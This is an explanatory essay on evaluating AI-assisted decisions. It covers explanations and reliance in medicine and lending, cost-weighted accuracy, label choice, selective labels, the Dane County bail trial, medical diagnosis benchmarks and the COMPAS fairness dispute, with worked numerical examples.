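Only the model's estimate significantly reduced the clinicians' error. Explanations made them more confident but had no significant effect on their accuracy, trust or reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in cases where the AI performs better than the person. The result reflects less badly on the clinicians than it might seem, because they normally measure the fetus and had no training in judging its age by eye.

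The measure of appropriate reliance here differs from the one in the loan example because an estimate in days is rarely exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was further away. A clinician's reliance could be appropriate even if their final estimate was wrong by several weeks.

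Explanations helped some clinicians and made others worse. Those who said the explanations helped tended to improve (the correlation between perceived helpfulness and change in error was −0.74), but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve. One clinician followed the model in 49% of cases before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. With only ten clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest average benefit. It also added the explanations last, so practice may account for part of any improvement.

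Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Among studies that measured each outcome directly, 24 of 33 reported a positive effect on trust, 25 of 33 on understanding and 23 of 34 on decisions. However, some of the positive results for decisions include the benefit of the AI itself, not just that of the explanations. In one study that the review counted as positive, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% unaided to 88.5% with AI predictions and heat maps. Predictions alone raised it to 87.7%, and the heat maps brought no significant further improvement.

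Safety results were worse. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had deliberately been made to get wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to provoke doubt, such as a pair supporting opposite diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

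Six studies are too few to settle the matter, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies in their review at high risk of bias, mainly because so few clinicians took part. The more plentiful results on trust don't show that explanations are safe, because an explanation that increases trust equally whether the model is right or wrong makes the model's errors more dangerous.

Clinicians can also ignore the system. In the review's only real-time trial in a working hospital department, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps from an accurate model and did not change their diagnoses. Laboratory studies, where the AI's advice is the main thing on the screen, may overestimate how much attention busy doctors pay to it.

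### Comparison with an ideal user

A final score of 79 out of 100 is hard to judge without knowing what score was achievable. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an imaginary user who makes the best possible use of the same file, first answer and advice. This ideal user knows how often the officer and the AI are right in each kind of case, but doesn't know the right answer to each case. When the officer and the AI disagree, the ideal user chooses the one more likely to be right.

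In the loan example, suppose 10 of the 30 disagreements concern applicants with a short credit history. The officer is right on 8 of these and the AI on 2. In the other 20, the AI is right on 16 and the officer on 4. Guo and colleagues' baseline is the score for always following whichever of the two is better overall, here the AI's 80. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal user, who follows the officer on short histories and the AI on the rest. Adding the 62 cases that both get right, this user scores 62 + 8 + 16 = 86. Combining the two can therefore add at most 6 correct decisions.

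Nobody could reach 100 by choosing between the two answers, since both are wrong in eight cases. If people could find no pattern in the disagreements from the file, the benchmark would be no higher than the baseline, and an experiment with those applications could never show that people add anything.

Guo and colleagues then divide the gap between the ideal user and a real one into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating the best score anyone could expect while following the AI exactly as often as the real officer did.

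| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the officer follows the AI (ideal: 20) | 15 | 25 |
| Ideal user's score | 86 | 86 |
| Best expected score at the officer's rate | 83 | 83 |
| Officer's score | 81 | 79 |
| Reliance loss | 3 | 3 |
| Discrimination loss | 2 | 4 |

With explanations, an officer who follows the AI 25 times does best by following it in all 20 cases with longer histories, which gives 16 right answers, and in 5 cases with short histories, which gives 1 more. The officer's own judgement in the remaining 5 cases gives another 4, for a total of 62 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 83 right answers. With advice only, the officer also gets 83 right by following the AI in 15 of the cases with longer histories.

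With explanations, the officers went from following the AI five times too seldom to following it five times too often. This shift from under-reliance to over-reliance doesn't explain their lower score, because both lower the score by exactly the same amount. The two extra mistakes come entirely from following the AI in the wrong cases. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore not address what the explanations made worse.

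The same distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. People and AI together beat either alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, since explanations had helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination. They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which telling people the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heat map of the words it had used.

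The benchmark also implies that an explanation can't improve the ideal user's choices, because it is calculated from the file and the model, and the ideal user already knows how reliable the advice is for every kind of file. An explanation can help only people who fall short of this ideal, by making them notice something or reason better. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show how the AI's advice relates to correct answers, whereas SHAP and LIME describe only how the AI decides. In the loan example, the officer would learn more from "when you disagree about short histories, the AI is usually wrong" than from the Shapley shares.

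Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, extend the approach to the explanations themselves. They calculate the best performance anyone could achieve with a given explanation, how far people's existing decisions fall short of that, and how much people improve when they receive the explanation. These measures can distinguish an explanation that contains nothing useful from a useful one that people fail to use. Even an accurate note about short histories would offer little to an officer who already overrules the AI in those cases.

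The benchmark is hard to set when every case in an experiment is unique, as hotel reviews are. The simplest calculation then in effect assumes that the ideal user knows the answer to each case, which makes real people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues used this calculation, then grouped similar cases together as a check, and their conclusions held.

A more serious objection is that participants often could not have done what the ideal user does. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can blame people's biases for poor decisions only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants would need to know roughly how often each outcome occurs, how the AI's advice relates to it, and how the experimenter will score their answers. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted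 decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's judgement, only 10 met this standard in even one condition.

They give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely. Even if it stays dry, the decision was a good one, given what the person knew. An officer who has never been told that the AI is poor at judging short histories isn't irrational to follow its advice on them. It also isn't irrational for an officer to refuse doubtful applicants because defaults are expensive, if the experimenter hasn't disclosed that every mistake counts equally.

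If officers with explanations get fewer decisions right than officers without them, the explanations failed to help in that experiment, whatever the officers knew. But the objection does undermine the diagnosis that people trusted the AI too much. Part of what looks like poor discrimination may be missing information, and feedback is one way to supply it, which fits Berger and colleagues' results.

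### Trust in an unfavourable ruling

In all these experiments, the person who saw the explanation could accept or reject the advice. Someone affected by a decision must instead choose whether to accept the outcome or challenge it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study of that choice by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another read how the AI worked, and a third read how it had reached its recommendation.

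Explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when participants were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to participants feeling respected. They say courts could use the results to strengthen trust in AI-assisted rulings and their perceived legitimacy.

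Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on which rulings people stop appealing. Suppose 80 of 100 unfavourable rulings are correct and 20 are wrong.

| | Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanations that reassure everyone equally | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Explanations that help people spot errors | 24 | 16 | 40 |

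Both kinds of explanation reduce appeals by a third, so they would get the same score in a survey that recorded only the average intention to appeal. But the reassuring kind leaves 12 wrong rulings unchallenged, compared with 8 before, while the informative kind leaves only 4. For an affected person, the equivalent of appropriate reliance would be accepting correct decisions and contesting wrong ones. Measuring this requires two separate rates, as it does for the loan officer, and they can't be calculated from the court study's averages. The study's participants also only imagined a ruling, and someone who stands to lose a home or custody of a child might appeal however respectful the explanation was.

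A court with a backlog would count either kind of explanation as a success. People who had rightly lost would also benefit, since they would avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal and might feel better treated. But a reassuring explanation could lead someone with a wrong ruling to give up their only chance to correct it. Likewise, if the letter about employment reassures the loan applicant with the mixed-up credit file, the lender will record higher trust and one fewer complaint.

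## Correct decisions: outcomes, labels and the cost of mistakes

To count its officers' mistakes, the lender had to know the right decision on each of its old applications. The simplest definition is based on outcomes, so approving someone who repays is correct, and so is refusing someone who would have defaulted. Explanations play no part in this standard, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters and which recorded outcome counts. The lender also has no outcomes for the people it refused.

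### From a prediction to a cut-off

A prediction, such as an 18% chance of default, is an estimate of what will happen. A decision also depends on what the lender stands to gain or lose. Suppose the lender makes $135 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $1,000 on a default. If p is the chance of default, then

expected profit = 135 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

This is above zero when

p / (1 − p) < 135 / 1,000 = 0.135

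The left side is the odds of default. The natural logarithm of 0.135 is about −2, so the lender refuses anyone who scores above −2.

That calculation leaves out the borrower. Suppose a repaid loan is also worth $200 to the person who receives it, perhaps because it replaces a more expensive debt. Counting this benefit raises the gain from a repaid loan to $335. Under this new standard the acceptable odds rise to 0.335, or log-odds of about −1.1, so an applicant who scores −1.5 is accepted instead of refused, even though the model and its prediction are the same. The applicant in the worked example would have this score if the delinquency were somebody else's but the inquiries were genuine. The loan would lose the lender $72 on average, but it would gain $91 with the borrower's benefit included.

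Counting the borrower's interests can also favour refusing a loan. If a default costs the borrower $1,000 as well, in collection fees and a damaged credit record, the highest acceptable odds of default are 335 / 2,000, or log-odds of about −1.8, and the applicant at −1.5 fails again. A letter listing the factors behind the score would be equally accurate under all of these standards, so the applicant could not tell from it which one the lender had used.

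One outcome does not show whether a decision was good, so evaluators need many cases. If the lender approves fifty people who score −4 and one defaults, approving that person was still sound. An officer who approved the original applicant on a whim and got the money back would have been lucky.

### Accuracy, calibration and expected cost

Accuracy is the proportion of decisions that match the outcomes. Expected cost weights each kind of mistake by the harm it does. For the lender, the average per applicant is

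expected cost = 1,000 × (share who default after approval) + 135 × (share refused who would have repaid)

Suppose the lender once approved 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores, and 100 of them defaulted. It can then work out what the results would have been with different cut-offs. The last column uses 335 instead of 135 to include the borrower's benefit.

| Refuse anyone who scores above | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Accuracy | Cost per applicant, lender only | Cost per applicant, borrower included |
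|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100 | 0 | 90% | $100 | $100 |
| 0 | 80 | 10 | 91% | $81 | $83 |
| −1.1 | 59 | 49 | 89% | $66 | $75 |
| −2 | 40 | 140 | 82% | $59 | $87 |

Accuracy is highest at a cut-off of 0, the point at which default becomes more likely than repayment, because it counts a $1,000 mistake and a $135 mistake equally. The lender's own costs are lowest at −2, which has the lowest accuracy in the table. When the borrower's benefit is included, −1.1 is best and −2 is worse than 0. An advertised accuracy of 91% would therefore be a poor reason to prefer a model, especially since approving everyone is 90% accurate.

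A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that those given a 12% chance happen about 12% of the time. The derivation of the cut-off assumes that the model is calibrated. If 20% of the applicants at −2 actually defaulted, the lender would lose an average of $92 on each of them while believing that it broke even. Calibration alone is not enough, however, because a model that gave each of the 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole but could not help the lender choose among them.

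### What the label records

All these measures compare the model's predictions with a label, the recorded outcome that counts as the right answer. "Default" might mean a payment more than 90 days late, or a debt that the lender has written off. A borrower who repays everything four months late has defaulted under the first definition but not the second. Which of two models is more accurate can therefore depend on the definition.

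A label can also measure something other than what the decision is for. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Algorithms of this type affected millions of patients. This one predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

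Suppose two patients are equally ill. Care for one costs $10,000 a year, while care for the other, who struggles to get appointments, costs $6,000. If extra help goes to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, the second patient will not get it, even if the model predicts both costs perfectly.

At any given risk score, the Black patients in the study were considerably sicker than the White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Yet *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* notes that cost looked like an effective stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. Testing the algorithm against spending could not have exposed the problem, which the researchers found by comparing the scores with other evidence of how ill people were.

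The researchers worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to make it predict a combination of health and cost, which greatly reduced the disparity. Unequal errors between groups raise questions of fairness, but using cost as the label was a mistake even by the programme's own aims, because it was meant to help the sickest patients and was choosing healthier ones. A faithful explanation of a patient's score would have listed the factors that predicted high spending, such as previous hospital visits, and doctors might have found it entirely sensible.

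The lender could make a similar mistake. Suppose one branch offers payment holidays to customers in difficulty and another sends them straight to debt collectors. Two borrowers with the same finances would then have different labels, and a model trained on those labels would partly learn which branch people used.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The lender could fill in the table of cut-offs only because it had approved all 1,000 applicants. Normally it learns how a loan turns out only if it makes the loan, so nobody will know whether the refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives bail as an example. When a judge keeps someone in jail, there is no record of what that person would have done if released.

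Missing outcomes affect training as well as testing. Suppose 200 past applicants had a short credit history and high card use. Officers approved 50 of them, all with a wealthy guarantor whom the file does not mention, and 5 of the 50 defaulted. The model would learn a default rate of 10% for this kind of applicant, which is low enough for approval. If 60 of the other 150 would have defaulted, the true rate is 32.5%, and the model would approve many bad loans. The model can also overestimate risk if officers turned down good borrowers out of prejudice, because those borrowers never had the chance to repay. Using cases from New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found that correcting for missing outcomes of this kind made predictions of defendants' misconduct more accurate.

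*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to get round the problem in a test. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, depending on what they predict the person would do if released. The researchers wanted to know whether an algorithm would choose better than the judges, but they had outcomes only for the defendants the judges had released.

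Researchers have compared strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases more or less at random. The same idea works for loans. Suppose two officers each receive 100 applications at random. The lenient officer approves 90, of whom 18 default, and the strict officer approves 70, of whom 10 default. The lender knows which of the lenient officer's 90 borrowers defaulted, so it can calculate how many defaults would have remained if the model had refused the 20 it rated riskiest. If 12 of those 20 defaulted, the remaining 70 include only 6 defaults, compared with the strict officer's 10. This requires no guesses about anyone who was refused a loan. But the method can only test making a lenient officer stricter, and it provides no evidence about people whom both officers would have refused.

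In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' policy simulations, using an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They found similar results in national data. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges often treated irrelevant details as informative.

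These estimates may overstate the algorithm's advantage. To simulate releasing people whom judges jailed, researchers have to predict what those people would have done, usually from released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed someone for a reason missing from the record, such as threatening behaviour in court. The prediction would then understate the risk of releasing that person. Random assignment of judges reduces this problem but cannot remove it for defendants whom nearly every judge would jail.

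Judges may also care about things that the algorithm does not predict. A judge who worries mainly about violence could reasonably jail fewer people who are likely to miss a court date and more who might hurt someone. A researcher who counted every offence equally would think that judge incompetent. The study partly addresses this problem, since its simulated gains extended to violent crime. But it concludes that machine learning is valuable only if researchers specify which harms and benefits count, and estimate without bias what would have happened under other decisions.

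A simulation also assumes that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, but they often override them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This supports the claim that algorithms can predict misconduct better than most judges, but it also suggests that much of the simulated gain would be lost in practice.

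A lender can fill some of the gaps in its records by approving a few people it would normally refuse. Each of these loans would lose $72 on average at a score of −1.5, which might be a reasonable price for the information, but $793 at the original applicant's score of 1.5. A court can hardly release or jail people at random to improve its data, but it can randomise something less drastic.

### A randomised trial of risk scores

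In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from this trial. At a first hearing, the judge chose between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail, which requires one.

The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses the person's age and nine factors about their criminal history, but not race or gender. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received its scores for the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The first two scores have six levels and the third is a yes-or-no flag. The judge also saw a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, which a fixed formula derives from the scores and local considerations such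 as the county's resources and tolerance of risk.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge chose signature bond, PSA chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA chose signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it. They demanded cash bail at nearly the same rate, in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. When judges and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher.

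Agreement is not the same as quality, so Ben-Michael and colleagues defined a correct decision by what the person would have done after release on a signature bond. Signature bond is correct for someone who would then stay out of trouble, and cash bail is correct for someone who would not. The expected loss has the same form as the lender's expected cost:

expected loss = (share wrongly released) + ℓ × (share wrongly given cash bail)

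The harm of a wrong release is set at 1, and ℓ is the harm of demanding bail unnecessarily, measured on the same scale. The corresponding figure for the lender is 0.135, meaning that refusing a good borrower costs 0.135 times as much as approving a bad one.

Nobody can count the unnecessary demands for cash bail directly, because nobody sees how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation still allows an estimate of the difference in mistakes between the two groups. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group. Without the PSA, the judge releases 740 people, of whom 580 behave well and 160 do not. With it, the judge releases 750, of whom 600 behave well and 150 do not. Because people were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number who would behave well if released. The second group has 20 more of these people released, so about 20 fewer must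 have received cash bail. Adding the 10 fewer wrong releases gives about 30 fewer mistakes, although the total number in each group remains unknown.

In the real trial, the PSA did not significantly improve judges' decisions. Judges made about as many mistakes with it as without it, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The same was true for men, women, white people and non-white people separately. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

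The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case, so they could work out a range for how it would have done. Following its recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did. Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on ℓ. With missed court dates as the outcome, the judges were clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. With new violent crime, they were clearly better if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below those values the results were inconclusive, so the data don't show which was better for someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as unnecessary cash bail. The PSA was not clearly better at any value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100.

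The simulations in which an algorithm outperformed judges involved different algorithms and different courts, so both findings could be right. The PSA's problem may also lie in the formula that converts its scores into advice, since a higher cut-off would have recommended cash bail less often. The result is strong evidence against following that advice automatically, but weaker evidence against the scores themselves. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too chose cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. Their prompt told it to choose bail if the risks were "too high", without defining that. Far stronger models now exist, but somebody would still have to make the value judgement of how much risk is too high.

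The analysis used interim data from around 40% of the cases in the trial. Its definition of a correct decision also counts cash bail as correct for people who would miss their court date whether or not they had to pay, although bail prevents nothing in these cases and may cost them money or keep them in jail. A fuller definition would compare what each person would do under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions because nobody can observe both. *Triage Score* (2026) takes this approach with data from a later trial of the PSA in Utah. It relies on having all the information that the judges saw, including the written statements that police submit to justify an arrest.

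Wisconsin's result is not unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They distinguish whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge and whether it changes what judges do, and a tool can meet the first two criteria without improving decisions.

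### What counts as the right diagnosis

A wrong decision to lend shows up in the lender's accounts if the borrower defaults. A medical diagnosis is harder to score, because the patient's recovery or death doesn't reliably show whether the diagnosis was right. Most tests of diagnostic AI therefore compare its answer with a diagnosis on record.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the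 system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the tool as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians on complex cases. It was nearly four times as accurate as the physicians who had no references. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, had only that less realistic comparison. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that its doctors could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues. The newer comparison is fairer, but it is still with individual physicians, and a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases this hard.

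In the test described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or system asks a specific question or orders a specific test. When the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, another language model, the judge, compares it with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

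The judge has to allow for differences in wording, because "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" could lead to the same treatment. A score of 4 means that the answer identifies the main disease but gets a minor detail wrong, and the patient's care would stay largely the same. A score of 3 means that the error would change the tests or the outlook, and a score of 1 means that following the diagnosis would probably harm the patient. The definition of a correct answer therefore depends partly on consequences, but most of that information is lost in the final percentage. Two systems could each score 80% even if one system's errors were all harmless near misses and the other's all led to dangerous treatment. A hospital would need to know the expected harm from each system's mistakes to distinguish between them.

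In the 2025 study, physicians checked the judge on 56 diagnoses by the AI system and 56 by people. They disagreed with it in five cases, and thought it was too strict in four of them. This is good evidence that the judge could recognise the published answer, with little sign that it inflated the system's score. The check did not test whether the published answer was right, though doctors had usually investigated these patients at length.

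Simulated cases have missing outcomes too, because doctors and AI systems often asked for tests that the real patient never had. When the gatekeeper replied that a result was not available, it revealed that the test was not needed for the diagnosis, so Nori and colleagues had it invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, none of which gave away the diagnosis. But because the gatekeeper is a model that already knows the diagnosis, it may invent clearer results than a real laboratory would return, with fewer false alarms and borderline readings. Ruling out a wrong diagnosis could then seem easier in the simulation than it is in practice.

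The journal's cases are also an unusual sample, because doctors publish cases that are instructive and come with a solution. In an ordinary clinic, many patients have something minor or get better before anyone finds out what was wrong. A system that suspects a serious disease in everyone might do well on the published cases but cause much needless worry and testing in the clinic. The emergency cases are a better guide to this risk, and the system's lead over physicians was smaller there, though still large (33 percentage points instead of 47). Published cases may also be in a model's training data. The 2025 study held back the 56 newest cases partly to check for memorisation, but that safeguard weakens as companies train new models on more recent text.

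To discourage indiscriminate testing, the benchmark also estimates the cost of each investigation, at $300 a visit plus the listed prices of the tests. A cheaper configuration of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the hard cases for less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. These figures cover the cost of reaching a diagnosis but not the consequences of a wrong one, which for a missed cancer could be far greater than the cost of any scan. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that tests of medical AI should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as final answers.

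Testing a model on the records of real patients avoids invented results. According to M3 Global Research, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, the charts of 76 emergency patients. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers graded its answers at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, so the test included the stage when little is known. But a chart contains only what the staff asked, noticed and wrote down, so a model that reads it benefits from their judgement and doesn't have to decide what to ask the patient.

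Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study will use real patients instead of simulated ones, but the label will still be a doctor's opinion. To find out whether the system improves care, researchers could randomise which doctors see its advice, as in Dane County, and then track the patients' outcomes.

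## Fair, consistent and justified decisions

A lender can count its mistakes correctly, weigh them by the harm they do, and still treat people badly. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 140 of 1,000 applicants. One spreads those refusals evenly, while most of the other's fall on people who recently moved to the country. They can be equally accurate, but many people would call the second model unfair. The applicant in the worked example might also complain that a different, equally accurate model would have approved the loan, or that the refusal letter gives no good reason for refusing anyone.

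Each complaint is based on a different standard. Fairness between groups is measured by comparing how often decisions are wrong, or unfavourable, for each group. Consistency means that a person's outcome should not depend on an arbitrary choice, such as which of several equally good models the lender used. Justification requires reasons that would support the decision if someone challenged it.

### The COMPAS dispute

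COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with the defendants' later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

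| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled low risk (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that precision was the right test. A judge who sees a higher-risk label can draw roughly the same conclusion from it whatever the defendant's race.

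*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Both sides could be right about the numbers, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. If p is a group's base rate, then

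false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any tool. Suppose a court uses a tool with a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of those, labelled high risk | 300 | 120 |
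| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

In each group, the tool labels 60% of reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get the label as those in group B.

Under the same formula, Black defendants in Broward County would have had a false positive rate of 27% instead of 45% if they had reoffended at the white rate, with precision and miss rate unchanged. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates between the groups, though not all of it. The base rates are open to question because they count arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is an error in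 the label.

### What the theorem rules out

When base rates differ, no tool can have the same precision, false positive rate and miss rate in both groups, unless it never labels anyone wrongly or never correctly flags anyone. Changing the cut-off doesn't help. Chouldechova also found large differences in the error rates at a cut-off of 7, which some critics had suggested because they thought ProPublica's was too low.

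The theorem doesn't determine which kind of equality to give up, and the same kind can be achieved in very different ways. The court could equalise both error rates by using a worse tool for group B, one that wrongly labels 320 people instead of 80. Precision in that group would fall to 27%, and nobody in group A would be better off. Or the court could collect better information about group A, until the tool wrongly labelled only 50 of its members. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 40%, and precision would be 86% in group A and 60% in group B. The unavoidable conflict between measures therefore doesn't justify leaving in place mistakes that the court could prevent.

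Which inequality matters most depends on how the label is used. Chouldechova considers a simple policy of giving longer sentences to people labelled high risk. If the label added a year, Black defendants in Broward County who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. The false positive rate is the obvious measure for people who would not reoffend. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and there the miss rate would matter more, because the people missed would not get the help they needed.

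### When equally accurate models disagree

The lender could have trained many different models. Its developers chose which inputs to include, how to fill gaps in the records and which cases to hold back for testing, and training often starts from random numbers. Other choices might have produced an equally accurate model that treats some people differently.

Suppose a second model adds no points for a short history combined with high card use, but does add points for taking out several loans in one year. The applicant has not done that, so their score is −2.5 and the lender approves. At a cut-off of −2, the first model made 180 mistakes on the lender's 1,000 past borrowers. If the second model also made 180, and 150 of them were about the same people as the first model's, each model was wrong about 30 people whom the other got right. The two models would then disagree about 60 people, or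 6%. If they had no mistakes in common, they would disagree about 360.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how often similarly accurate models disagree in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using ProPublica's data among others. They looked for simple models that were about 1% less accurate than the best one they could find. One of these models contradicted the best model's prediction for over 17% of defendants. For 44% of defendants, at least one of them did. The researchers deliberately searched for the models that disagreed most, so a court that retrained its tool would probably see fewer changes. Still, for a large minority of defendants, the tool's accuracy was no reason to prefer one prediction to its opposite.

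It is less clear that this wrongs anyone. The lender applied one rule to everybody, and any model would have refused some borderline applicants. Human loan officers are inconsistent too, and an applicant can be unlucky and get a strict one. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when the same algorithm, or several trained on the same data, shuts a person out of many opportunities. Suppose half of all equally accurate models would refuse the applicant. If ten lenders each pick a model independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 1 in 1,024, but if they all buy the same model, it is 1 in 2.

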